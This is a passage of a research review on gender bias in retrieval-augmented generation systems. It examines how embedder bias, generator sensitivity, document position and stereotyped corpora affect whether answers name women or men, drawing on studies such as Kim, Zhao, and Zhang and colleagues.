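| SKR (retrieves only if needed) | 45.2% | 47.8% | −2.6 |
| Selective-Context (compresses the passages) | 48.4% | 47.7% | +0.7 |
| Iter-RetGen (retrieves repeatedly) | 47.8% | 47.6% | +0.2 |
| FLARE (retrieves when unsure) | 39.0% | 36.4% | +2.6 |

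Without retrieval, accuracy was almost equal for women and men. Plain RAG lowered it by 4.3 points when the right answer was a woman and left it unchanged when the right answer was a man, so it met neither of Dehghan and McDonald's standards. If the questions were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 points, but the questions share 48 subjects, so the real uncertainty is larger.

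The encoder probably does not explain the whole gap between questions about women and men. Selective-Context starts with the same embedder and the same number of passages as plain RAG, then removes the less informative text, and its gap disappeared. The way the generator handled the passages must therefore matter too. Plain RAG named the wrong person in only about 2% of replies for either gender, so most of its errors were presumably answers such as "Both" or "Neither".

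The results when neither person was relevant also make it hard to say that retrieval simply disadvantaged women. Plain RAG correctly answered "Neither" 22% of the time, compared with 52% without retrieval. When it wrongly chose one person, it chose the woman 58% of the time, up from 53% without retrieval. Plain RAG therefore missed relevant women more often than relevant men, but also named irrelevant women more often than irrelevant men.

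### Group disparity and the choice of embedder

For questions where both people are relevant, Wu and colleagues use a measure called group disparity (GD):

$$\text{GD} = \frac{W - M}{W + M + B}$$

W is the number of replies that name only the woman, M is the number that name only the man, and B is the number that answer "Both". Plain RAG named only the woman in 22.0% of these replies and only the man in 24.2%, for a GD of −0.022. Without retrieval, GD was −0.015. All of these answers count as correct, so GD measures whether the system names women or men more often, not how accurate it is.

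On these questions, Wu and colleagues also swapped the retriever. BM25 generally moved the answers toward women, E5-base gave the most balanced results, and the larger E5-large moved them toward men. They measured retrieval quality as the MRR of the two people's own articles within the top five:

| Embedder | MRR, women's articles | MRR, men's articles |
|---|---|---|
| E5-base | 0.543 | 0.434 |
| E5-large | 0.204 | 0.242 |

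This is the study's best evidence that the encoder affects the difference in quality between questions about women and men, because the corpus, questions and generator stayed the same. E5-base ranked women's articles higher, while E5-large ranked men's higher. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger embeddings capture more complex relationships and also more bias, but two models are too few to establish that. The drop for both genders is also suspicious, because a larger version of an embedder normally retrieves about as well as the smaller one or better. Perhaps something in the set-up suited E5-large badly.

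Better retrieval for women did not reliably make the answers favor women. E5-base ranked women's articles higher, yet plain RAG's answers leaned slightly toward men. In a further test, the researchers replaced two retrieved passages with the two correct ones, which made the evidence equally good for both people. GD was −0.133 with the man's passage first and −0.009 with the woman's first. The average, −0.071, evens out the effect of order and still shows a preference for men. The embedder can't have caused this remaining preference, because the test supplied the correct passages directly.

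### Differences between topics

Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the disparity separately for nine topics in two datasets: the TREC collection that Wu and colleagues used, and RoMQA. Questions in RoMQA have many right answers, such as people with a given occupation and birthplace. Each test question offers one woman and one man who are both right answers, and only "Both" counts as correct.

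E5-base retrieved 30 documents, and a cross-encoder picked the best five for the generator. The table gives five of the 18 results. The last column is the difference between how often the system named only the man and how often it named only the woman.

| Dataset and topic | Recall@5, women | Recall@5, men | Lean of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoMQA, actors and filmmakers | 92.9% | 91.2% | 2.1 points toward men |
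| RoMQA, human rights | 97.9% | 95.7% | 3.6 points toward women |
| RoMQA, Southeast Asia | 88.7% | 90.6% | 4.1 points toward women |
| TREC, former countries | 92.3% | 81.1% | 0.8 points toward men |
| TREC, sociology | 91.9% | 98.7% | 4.0 points toward men |

On RoMQA, the system found women's articles more often than men's in eight of the nine topics, but its answers favored men in four. Across both datasets, the answers favored the gender with higher recall in nine of 18 cases, no more than expected by chance. Higher recall for one gender was therefore a poor predictor of which gender the answers favored in these tests.

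In RoMQA, as in RaB, gaps in opposite directions cancel out when averaged. The signed average of its nine answer gaps is 0.6 points toward women, while their average size is 1.7 points.

Park and colleagues measured recall after the cross-encoder had reranked the documents, so the encoder's contribution to the recall gaps is hard to determine. The system's search text also contained both people's names. Finding an article by name is easier than finding an unnamed person who fits a description, which may be why recall was mostly above 85%. A gender gap could be larger on questions that don't name anyone. The TREC results include thousands of pairs, but each topic has only one underlying question, which limits how far the results generalize.

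### The gap between retrieval and response

Avula, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Fairness Gap Between Retrieval and Generation in RAG Systems*, examined open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. They combined 46 TREC subjects with eight templates, such as how a subject has developed over time, to produce 368 questions. Instead of accuracy, they measured how far each group's exposure was from a target:

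$$\text{EE-L} = \sum_g \left(\xi_g - \xi_g^*\right)^2$$

Here ξ_g is the exposure of group g and ξ*_g is its target. For gender, the target is halfway between the gender mix of the relevant articles and an equal split. If 30% of the relevant articles are about women, the target is 40% women and 60% men. A system that gives women 30% of the exposure and men 70% scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A higher score means less fair exposure, but because the differences are squared, the score doesn't show which group received more than its target. Giving women 50% would also score 0.02.

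A passage's exposure in a retrieved list depends on its rank, while its exposure in a response depends on how many of the response's sentences it supports, with extra weight for sentences that resemble the rest of the response. The researchers compared the fairness of the lists and the responses with 8, 16 and 32 passages in the prompt. The responses were less fair in all three cases, and the gap was widest with 8 passages.

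Unfair retrieval also strongly predicted unfair responses. A 0.01 increase in the retrieval score was associated with a response score that was higher by 0.0097 with 8 passages, 0.0080 with 16 and 0.0077 with 32. With more passages, the generator has more freedom to choose among them.

Avula and colleagues also compared BM25 with BGE, a BERT-type embedder. If both had a retrieval score of 0.02 with 8 passages, the response score would be about 0.019 with BGE and 0.030 with BM25. The difference was not significant with 16 or 32 passages. Because this comparison holds retrieval fairness equal, it doesn't show that BGE retrieves more fairly. BGE reranked only BM25's top 500 passages rather than searching the whole collection.

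The study covers gender and geography and reports no separate results for gender. It supports the general idea that skewed retrieval leads to skewed responses, but the effect for women and men could be larger or smaller than these figures.

### Different questions and scarcer sources

Real questions about women and men also differ in subject and difficulty, and these differences can produce a large gap even when the encoder is unbiased. In *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021) found that a BERT model correctly answered 82% of 196 Natural Questions items about women and 71% of 610 about men. The model found answers by reading text, so a biased retriever can't explain the 11-point gap.

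Once Gor and colleagues accounted for profession and other features that make a question easier, gender had no significant effect. The Natural Questions items about women are often about entertainers, and the model did worse on questions about scientists. On TriviaQA, where the system did use a BERT-type retriever, they found no significant relationship between gender and accuracy. They warn against reading this as proof of equal treatment, since women appear in only about a fifth of the TriviaQA questions about people, and the datasets contain little about women scientists.

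The available sources can also differ. Suppose a good biography needs 20 facts, and the web has 16 of them for a man but only 8 for a woman. A neutral retriever that finds three-quarters of the available facts for each person gives the generator 12 facts about the man and 6 about the woman. Recall is 75% for both, because it is the share of available facts that the retriever finds, but the woman's biography will probably be worse.

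*Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (Fan and Gardent, 2022) studied this problem with an early RAG system that wrote biographies from web pages. RoBERTa, a BERT-type encoder, selected about 40 sentences for each section, and a language model wrote the section from them. Fan and Gardent tested the system on 1,527 biographies of women and on a general set of biographies. The web pages contained 24.9% of the words in the women's Wikipedia articles, compared with 39.8% for the general set.

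Each generated biography received a ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words that the biography shares with the real article.

| System | Women | Biographies in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 or so words of the search results | 17.4 | 19.0 | 1.6 |
| Sentences chosen by the encoder | 18.8 | 21.4 | 2.6 |
| The same, with memory of earlier sections | 19.3 | 21.8 | 2.5 |

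The full system scored lowest for women in Africa, at 17.3. The encoder improved biographies of women less than biographies in general. It may have selected worse sentences for women, or there may have been fewer useful sentences to select from. The lower overlap makes the second explanation more likely, especially since there was already a gap of 1.6 when the encoder selected no sentences.

The general set includes both women and men, so the comparison isn't strictly between the two. The women's articles were also shorter and included only those that Wikipedia's editors had rated highly. Part of the gap may also come from the training data. When Fan and Gardent trained the system further on other women's biographies, scores for women in Asia and Africa rose by about half a point, even though the system had no new web evidence about them.

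## How the gender of retrieved documents carries into the answer

The third premise of the argument is that generators follow the documents they receive. As an example, Kim and colleagues asked who is known for leading a movement for civil rights and social justice. With the original GTE-base embedder, the top document was about Martin Luther King Jr., and the generator, Llama 3.1 405B, named him. After they retrained the embedder to prefer documents about women, the top document was about Rosa Parks, and the same generator named her, which is also a correct answer.

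### The linear relation

Kim and colleagues model this effect with a straight line:

$$R_b = s \cdot E_b + L_b + \varepsilon$$

All three biases use the scale of E_b, from −1 (only men) to 1 (only women).

- **E_b**, the embedder bias, describes the top document for each question.
- **L_b**, the generator bias, describes the generator's answers when the system retrieves nothing.
- **R_b**, the output bias, describes the answers of the whole system.
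- **s**, the sensitivity, is how much R_b changes when E_b changes by one unit.
- **ε** covers everything else, such as a document so irrelevant that the generator ignores it.

If s is 1, raising E_b by 0.1 raises R_b by 0.1, which means five answers in every 100 switch from a man to a woman. If s is 0, the gender of the documents has no effect on the answers.

Setting R_b to zero and ignoring ε gives E_b = −L_b/s, the embedder bias that would balance the answers. For a generator with an L_b of −0.4 and a sensitivity of 0.5, this is 0.8. With a sensitivity of 0.3, it would have to be 1.33, which is impossible because E_b cannot exceed 1. An embedder can therefore fully offset a generator's bias only if s is at least as large as the magnitude of L_b.

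### Twenty embedders and six generators

To estimate the line, Kim and colleagues retrained GTE-base to different degrees and chose 20 versions spread evenly across the range of bias. They paired each version with each of six generators from 2024. All 120 systems answered the same 145 open questions, using only the top document retrieved from the same Wikipedia passages. Each generator's 20 sets of answers differed only in the embedder used, so any differences between them must come from the embedder.

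| Generator | Generator alone (L_b) | System with original GTE-base (R_b) | E_b at which R_b is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.53 | −0.51 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | 0.38 |

The original GTE-base had an E_b of −0.25, so every component and every system leaned toward men. R_b rose roughly linearly with E_b for all six generators, reaching zero when E_b was between 0.32 and 0.38. If every top document were about only one gender, an E_b of 0.38 would mean that 69 of every 100 were about women and 31 about men.

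The first two columns of numbers differ by at most 0.10, which could be chance with 145 questions. Retrieval could still affect the gender of the answers substantially. The documents and the generators both leaned toward men, so the average could stay about the same even if the generator replaced its own choices with the documents'. The effect of the documents can be seen only when the embedder changes.

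### A rough estimate for Llama 8B

Two points on the Llama 8B line are enough for a rough estimate of s. With the original embedder, E_b is −0.25 and R_b is −0.62. At the balance point, E_b is 0.38 and R_b is 0.

$$s \approx \frac{0-(-0.62)}{0.38-(-0.25)} = \frac{0.62}{0.63} \approx 0.98$$

The line then crosses E_b = 0 at about −0.98 × 0.38 = −0.37. This line is estimated from two points and is not the one that Kim and colleagues fitted to their 20 embedders. Sampling error in the −0.62 alone could move the slope by about 0.2 in either direction. The same calculation gives slopes from 0.83 to 1.12 for the other five generators, so the differences between generators may not be real. But all six slopes are close to 1, which suggests that the gender of the answers changed almost one for one with the gender of the documents.

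The estimated intercept for Llama 8B is −0.37, but the equation predicts L_b, which is −0.52, if ε is zero. The intercept is closer to zero than L_b for all six generators, by 0.15 to 0.29. Random noise would not shift all six in the same direction, so a generator's bias without retrieval seems to overstate the bias it contributes once it has a document.

One likely reason is that the generator's own bias affects the answer mainly when the document doesn't indicate a gender. Suppose that, of 100 top documents, 45 are about a man, 20 are about a woman and 35 are about nobody in particular. E_b is then −0.25. If Llama 8B names the person in the document whenever there is one, and otherwise names men and women in its usual proportions, it will name about 72 men and 28 women. R_b is then −0.44, which is more male than the documents because the generator adds its own bias in the 35 cases where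 the document is about nobody in particular. If the 65 documents about a man or a woman were evenly split between the two, R_b would be −0.18. The real process must be more complicated, since these two values are less male than the observed −0.62 and the estimated −0.37, respectively.

### When component biases conflict

The intercept is the output bias expected with a neutral embedder. By the two-point estimates, a system that retrieved equal numbers of documents about women and men would still have an output bias of −0.30 to −0.40, or roughly two men named for every woman. Checking only the retrieved documents would not reveal this bias. Kim and colleagues conclude that balanced answers require an embedder whose bias opposes the generator's, and that making each component neutral is not always the best approach.

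The corpus can also conflict with the embedder. Kim and colleagues built a corpus of 352 documents, half about women and half about men, then varied the proportions, using Llama 405B as the generator. The output bias changed linearly with the proportions for both the original embedder and the version that had balanced the answers. With the latter, small changes to the corpus left the answers close to balanced. With a heavily retrained embedder, the relation was not linear, presumably because such an embedder keeps retrieving documents about women until very few are left.

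Sensitivity also depends on the subject. In a parallel test on political questions, most generators responded less to the documents, and they differed much more from one another. The embedder bias needed for balance ranged from −0.22 to 0.53, and no embedder could balance Qwen 2 7B. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and occupations, but not to balance the public figures they name. A generator with a strong bias of its own can still be sensitive to the documents. Mistral had a political bias of −0.81, yet it responded more to them than the nearly neutral Gemma models did. Predicting a system's output bias therefore requires measuring sensitivity (s) for that generator and that kind of question.

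Kim and colleagues found the same straight-line pattern for gender with a second embedder (E5-base-v2), a second Wikipedia corpus and four more generators. They also found it when they kept the original embedder and shifted the questions' embeddings toward the word "female", so the pattern is unlikely to be a side effect of retraining. But both embedders are small BERT-type models, and the researchers created most of the range in E_b on purpose. The study therefore shows what happens when an embedder's bias changes, but it doesn't measure how much the embedders on the market differ.

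### Several documents in the prompt

Most RAG systems give the generator more than one document. Zhao and colleagues extended the equation to k documents by giving each position in the prompt its own weight:

$$R_b = \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p \cdot E_b^{\,p} + L_b + \varepsilon$$

E_b^p is the bias of the documents at position p, averaged over all questions, and w_p is the generator's sensitivity to that position. The sum of the weights is the amount R_b changes when the bias at every position changes by one unit.

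Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator has weights of 0.5 and 0.3 for two positions and an intercept of −0.1. If E_b is −0.2 at the first position and −0.4 at the second, R_b is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × (−0.4) − 0.1 = −0.32. If the two E_b values are swapped, R_b is −0.36. The system retrieves the same documents in both cases, but the second order puts the more male-leaning set in the first position, where the generator is more sensitive.

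To estimate the weights, Zhao and colleagues controlled the gender of the documents directly. For each question, they retrieved candidates from both the women's and men's halves of their corpus of short biographies. At each position, the system then drew a woman's biography with a chosen probability m, which gives an expected E_b^p of 2m − 1, or 0.6 when m is 0.8.

The experiment covered every combination of six bias levels across two documents (36 combinations), four levels across three documents (64) and three levels across five documents (243). For each combination, four generators answered the corpus's 220 occupation questions by choosing between a woman and a man who both fit the occupation. For "philosopher", one pair was Susanne Langer and Plato.

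### How well the weighted model fits

Zhao and colleagues fitted the weights on four-fifths of the combinations and predicted R_b for the rest, repeating this until every combination had a prediction. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average R_b.

With two documents, R² for gender was between 0.987 and 0.991 for all four generators. With five, it was still at least 0.973 for Llama 3.1 8B but fell to 0.398 for Gemma 2 9B, perhaps because Gemma often refused to answer. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B still followed the general trend with more documents, but the fitted model underestimated some of their most extreme results.

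The design makes a nearly straight line likely, so the high scores are less surprising than they look. Suppose a system retrieves one document, and the generator picks the woman for 90% of questions when the document is about a woman and for 10% when it is about a man. If a random half of the documents are about women, the expected result is 50%, halfway between the two rates. Any generator's expected result would also be halfway between its own two rates. With several documents, only interactions between them can make the relationship nonlinear.

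R² can be high even when documents interact strongly. If a generator always followed the majority of three documents, the effect of each document would depend entirely on the other two, which contradicts the linear model's assumption that their effects add up. Yet the best linear model for this generator would have an R² of about 0.91 on the three-document grid. The fit is good enough for predicting output bias, but it doesn't establish that documents act independently. The size of the weights is more informative than the fit.

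### Which positions matter

For gender, Llama was most sensitive to documents in the early positions and Qwen to those in the later ones, while Gemma and Mistral were more evenly sensitive across positions. Each position mattered less as the number of documents grew. Changing only the top document would therefore give an operator less control over the answers when a system retrieves five documents than when it retrieves fewer.

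With five documents, some weights were negative, meaning that putting more women at those positions slightly reduced the number of women the generator chose. Zhao and colleagues suggest redundant or conflicting information as the cause. Sampling error could also explain the negative weights very close to zero, since it could shift a weight by about 0.01 in this experiment.

Generators may also give early documents more weight because those documents match the question better. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that generators relied more on the first documents when the documents were in ranked order, but about equally on all positions when the researchers shuffled them. This might explain part of Llama's pattern, but not Qwen's greater reliance on later documents.

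A document's position in the prompt seems to matter less in newer models, at least for finding facts. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. In English, accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points across positions for GPT-5.2 and by 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. Earlier research had found drops of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. Accuracy varied even less when DeepSeek's models reasoned before answering. But a model that can find the right document anywhere in the prompt might still favor the first when all 20 offer an acceptable answer, as they can on an open question about famous people.

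### Answers and refusals with and without retrieval

Zhao and colleagues also ran the four generators on documents retrieved by GTE-base, without controlling the documents' gender. The table shows the output bias, with the share of refusals, if any, in parentheses.

| Generator | No retrieval | 1 document | 2 documents | 3 documents | 5 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.073 | −0.800 | −0.800 | −0.755 | −0.664 |
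| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.255 | −0.791 | −0.755 | −0.645 | −0.482 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 (100%) | −0.782 (0.9%) | −0.764 (2.7%) | −0.623 (3.2%) | −0.495 (5%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.032 (96.8%) | −0.673 (14.5%) | −0.486 (43.2%) | −0.468 (48.6%) | −0.418 (53.6%) |

Without retrieval, Llama chose 102 women and 118 men. With one retrieved document, it chose 22 women and 198 men. The top documents had the same split between women and men, which suggests that Llama usually chose the gender in the document it was given.

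Most of that change comes from the corpus rather than the encoder. If the top documents had been chosen at random within the right occupation, about 49 would have been about women. If Llama had matched the gender of those documents, the corpus alone would have lowered its count of women from 102 to 49. The encoder can explain at most the further fall from 49 to 22.

Refusals count as zero in R_b, so they can hide a bias. Mistral scored 0 without retrieval because it refused every question. Gemma answered only seven questions without retrieval, and its score of −0.032 implies that it chose the man all seven times. With one document, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 96.8% to 14.5%, and it chose 168 men and 20 women.

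Gemma's score moves toward zero as the number of documents grows, but only because the model refuses to answer more often. Among the questions it answered, its bias went from −0.79 with one document to −0.90 with five, when it chose 97 men and 5 women. Mistral did become more balanced, with a bias of −0.52 among the questions it answered with five documents.

Zhao and colleagues take the drop in refusals as a sign that even simple retrieval can weaken a model's safeguards. Another, more innocent explanation is that a document about one of two equally qualified people gives the generator a good reason to prefer that person, which it lacks without any context.

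### Prompts and question formats

Both studies used conditions that encourage the generator to follow the documents. Zhao and colleagues told it to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT". If the context describes only one of the two people, this instruction nearly determines the choice. Kim and colleagues used a less direct prompt for gender questions, which put the document before the question and asked for just one name, without telling the generator how to use the document.

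The questions also had no single right answer, so a generator could follow any relevant document without making a mistake. A sensitivity near 1 is therefore probably close to the upper limit.

The effect seems to shrink when the generator can answer "Both". Park and colleagues allowed that answer and retrained their retriever to favor one gender, following Kim and colleagues' approach. When they retrained it toward men for the RoMQA questions, the answers moved toward men in seven of nine topics, and when they retrained it toward women for the TREC questions, the answers moved toward women in all nine. But the average shift was only about 1 percentage point in each case.

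We can't calculate s from this result, because Park and colleagues did not report how much the retraining changed E_b. The cross-encoder and the names in the search text may also have weakened the effect, and the researchers avoided retraining settings that greatly reduced accuracy. Still, a biased embedder apparently has much less influence when the question already names the candidates and the generator can choose both.

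### Newer generators

No one seems to have published a measurement of gender sensitivity for any of the leading generators of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from studies of factual questions, in which researchers give a model a document that contradicts what it learned in training.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a one-sentence false statement before each of 450 questions, such as who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the statement, Claude still switched to the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Prompting models to use their own knowledge reduced the rate much more, to between 6% and 71% across five models.

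*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used longer false passages written like news reports. Its basic prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and give the answer it judged correct. Under that prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 42.7% of questions about events before its training cutoff and 92.0% of questions about later events, where it mostly had no knowledge to draw on. Asking it to check the passage's reliability and then answer from the passage raised the rate for the earlier events to 74.8%.

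Newer models do follow retrieved documents, but how often depends on the prompt and on whether the model already has a firm answer. An operator could therefore change this sensitivity by rewording the prompt. Models should follow documents more readily on gender questions of the kind Kim and colleagues used, because the document doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training. But a model that strongly associates "famous physicist" with Einstein might name him whatever the document is about.

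Results from invented conflicts may also not apply to ordinary retrieved text. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a research summary, reports that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject a document. Models also make more use of documents that closely resemble the question, as those chosen by a dense retriever tend to do. But they relied more on their training for common-sense questions, where the documents seldom contradicted it. These findings suggest different outcomes for open questions about people, so a direct test is still needed.

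### Longer answers

Both studies of the linear relation reduced each answer to one name or one choice. In ordinary use, a question about influential astronomers will often get several names with a few sentences on each. The generator can then include both women and men from the retrieved documents, or add people whom the documents don't mention.

Long answers would also need a different bias measure, one that counts the people named or measures the amount of text about each. Under Kim and colleagues' yes/no labels, an answer that names four men and one woman would count as both male and female, and so contribute zero to R_b.

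The study by Avula and colleagues comes closest to giving a value of s for women and men, because it scored whole responses and found that unfair retrieval strongly predicted unfair responses. But its scores don't separate gender from geography or show which group benefits.

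## Whether retrieval raises or lowers gender bias in answers

The output bias R_b compares how often a system names women and men, but it doesn't show whether the answers follow stereotypes. As with RaB, opposite stereotypes cancel out, so a system that always picks the woman as the secretary and the man as the engineer has an R_b of 0 if it gets equal numbers of each question. A system that always picked the man on the same questions would have an R_b of −1, but only half of its answers would fit the stereotype. Measuring stereotyped answers requires different questions and a different score, and the studies that have done this have produced conflicting results on whether retrieval makes the bias worse.

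### BBQ and the Diff-Bias score

The usual test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Parrish, Chen and colleagues introduced in *BBQ* (2021). It has 58,492 multiple-choice questions on stereotypes about gender, age, religion and other characteristics. In one gender item, a girl and a boy stay after math class to talk to the teacher. The question is either "Who is bad at math?" or "Who is good at math?", and the options are the girl, the boy and a phrase meaning "unknown".

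An ambiguous context stops there, so the correct answer is "unknown". A disambiguated context adds facts that settle the question, such as that the boy wants a harder class and the girl is afraid of failing. Asking both questions separates a stereotype from a general preference for one person, because a model that always picks the girl gives a stereotyped answer to one question and a counter-stereotyped answer to the other.

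Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *KoBBQ*, a Korean version of the test, defined the Diff-Bias score. For ambiguous contexts, it is:

$$\text{Diff-Bias} = \frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}} - n_{\text{counter-stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

If a model answers 100 ambiguous questions with 60 "unknown", 27 stereotyped and 13 counter-stereotyped answers, its Diff-Bias is 14%, usually written as 14. A model that answers at random scores about 0, so the score is hard to interpret without the share of correct answers. The score also can't exceed the share of questions on which the model picks a person. Diff-Bias can therefore rise because the model picks a person more often, or because a larger share of those picks are stereotyped.

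For disambiguated contexts, Diff-Bias is the accuracy when the correct answer fits the stereotype minus the accuracy when it contradicts it. For example, accuracies of 80% and 75% give a score of 5.

### Stereotyped documents and 16 generators

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, gave 16 generators BBQ questions along with retrieved sentences. Their corpus combines nine bias datasets into 64,142 single-sentence documents, 22,041 of them about gender. The sentences come in pairs, such as "women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. The researchers used these pairs to build one corpus of stereotyped sentences, one of counter-stereotyped sentences and one with both. OpenAI's embedder text-embedding-ada-002 retrieved the top ten sentences for each question.

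The table gives Diff-Bias on ambiguous gender questions for five of the generators, and the average for all 16.

| Generator | No retrieval | Stereotyped | Mixed | Counter-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 10.02 | 24.01 | 15.43 | 10.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
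| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |
| Average of all 16 | 7.3 | 15.6 | 7.1 | 2.0 |

Stereotyped documents raised every generator's bias score, and for ten generators the confidence intervals with and without retrieval did not overlap. Zhang and colleagues write that counter-stereotyped documents lowered the bias of every model, but their results show three exceptions: Qwen 7B Instruct, Qwen 72B Instruct and o4-mini. The mixed corpus raised the score for eight generators and lowered it for eight, with almost no change on average. The effect of retrieval on bias therefore depended on what the documents said.

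The researchers also varied the proportion of stereotyped sentences for two generators. As the proportion fell from 100% to 0% in steps of 25 points, Diff-Bias for Qwen 7B Instruct fell from 24.0 to 20.7, 15.4, 11.5 and 10.2. For Qwen 14B Instruct, it fell by a similar amount, from 4.6 to −8.4. These changes of 13 or 14 points are small for a complete reversal of the corpus, compared with the almost one-for-one relation between documents and answers on open questions about famous people.

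The prompt probably accounts for some of that difference. It called the retrieved sentences "social impressions" and warned that they might contain biases or stereotypes. One of its two versions also told the model to focus only on the question. Most RAG systems include no such warning in their prompts, so their generators might follow stereotyped documents more readily.

The pattern was similar when the same sentences were machine-translated into other languages. In Chinese, the average gender score for five generators rose from 8.96 to 31.76 with stereotyped documents and fell to −8.33 with counter-stereotyped ones. On *JBBQ* (2024), the Japanese version of the test, the average rose from 1.50 to 11.22 with stereotyped documents, but it also rose to 4.28 with counter-stereotyped ones. Reviewers found that 16% of a sample of the Japanese translations had lost their gender pronouns, which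 may have weakened the contrast between the two corpora.

### Fewer "unknown" answers

In 14 of the 16 generators, retrieval reduced the share of "unknown" answers to ambiguous gender questions, whichever corpus the documents came from. Combining those shares with Diff-Bias shows how much of the change comes from generators answering more often. The calculation assumes that every answer other than "unknown" picks one of the two people.

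| Generator and corpus | Picks a person | Share of those picks that are stereotyped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no retrieval | 54.8% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5, stereotyped | 72.2% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, mixed | 72.4% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5, counter-stereotyped | 77.9% | 53% |
| o4-mini, no retrieval | 4.1% | 76% |
| o4-mini, stereotyped | 13.6% | 86% |
| o4-mini, mixed | 14.0% | 76% |
| o4-mini, counter-stereotyped | 19.7% | 62% |

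With the mixed corpus, o4-mini's picks were no more stereotyped than before. Its Diff-Bias rose entirely because it picked a person more than three times as often. Counter-stereotyped documents made its picks less stereotyped, but its score still rose because it made nearly five times as many picks. A generator that scores very low because it rarely picks anyone can therefore become more biased by this measure when given almost any documents that seem relevant to the question.

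### When the context settles the answer

Stereotyped documents had less effect on disambiguated questions, which the prompt already answers. They raised Diff-Bias by an average of 4.0 points on these questions, compared with 8.4 on ambiguous ones. For o4-mini, the score on disambiguated questions went from −4.56 to −3.77, and accuracy stayed at about 96%.

Some models changed much more than the average. GPT-3.5 went from −9.33 to 7.14, a bigger shift than on the ambiguous questions, and Mistral 7B Instruct went from 0.50 to 14.09. Before retrieval, GPT-3.5 was more accurate when the correct answer contradicted the stereotype than when it fitted, but with stereotyped documents the reverse was true.

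### BM25 and two embedders

To compare retrievers, Zhang and colleagues kept the mixed corpus and replaced the OpenAI embedder with BM25 or Contriever, a BERT-type dense retriever. The first row of the table gives the share of retrieved sentences that were stereotyped, and the other rows give Diff-Bias on ambiguous gender questions.

| | No retrieval | OpenAI embedder | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
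| Stereotyped sentences retrieved | | 48.6% | 46.0% | 59.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 11.31 | 17.41 | 9.77 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.65 | 6.80 | 9.18 | 10.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 10.02 | 15.43 | 16.27 | 15.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.77 | 0.55 | 7.39 | 5.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | −2.38 | −3.08 | −0.20 | −1.64 |

BM25 retrieved the fewest stereotyped sentences but led to the highest Diff-Bias for four of the five generators. One possible reason is that BM25 matches words, so the sentences it retrieves may more often be about the same job or trait as the question. A single stereotyped sentence about secretaries could affect a question about a secretary more than several about driving, which a count of stereotyped sentences doesn't capture.

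The results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that all three retrievers consistently amplify bias and that word-based retrieval is more sensitive to it. Both 14B models scored lower with the OpenAI embedder than without retrieval. Only GPT-3.5 with BM25 scored high enough above its no-retrieval result that the confidence intervals did not overlap. For the other models, the BM25 and Contriever scores differed by about 2 points or less, while most of the intervals extend more than 4 points either side.

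### Retrieval from ordinary text

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, used ordinary text rather than sentences that state stereotypes, which few companies would use as a corpus. The text came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and a random 0.5% of C4, a large web crawl. The embedder all-mpnet-base-v2 retrieved the top five passages of about 250 words, and Llama 3 8B Instruct filled in a blank in a sentence. In one example, "Julius had experience with rescuing BLANK in distress", the choice is between "women" and "men".

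The score for each sentence compares the probabilities that the model gives to the stereotyped word s and the counter-stereotyped word a:

$$\text{bias} = \max\{0,\ \log P(s) - \log P(a)\}$$

The average score for gender fell from 2.11 without retrieval to 1.66 with either corpus. If the scores use natural logarithms, a score of 2.11 on a single sentence would mean the stereotyped word was about eight times as likely as the other word, and a score of 1.66 would mean it was about five times as likely.

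This fall of about a fifth could come from weaker stereotypes, from lower confidence in the model's choices, or from both. The score can't go below zero, so a preference for the counter-stereotyped word doesn't offset a preference for the stereotyped one. If a model has a log difference of +4 on one sentence and −4 on another, its average score is 2, although it has no overall lean. If long and mostly irrelevant passages then make the model less sure of both choices, and the differences shrink to +3 and −3, the score falls to 1.5.

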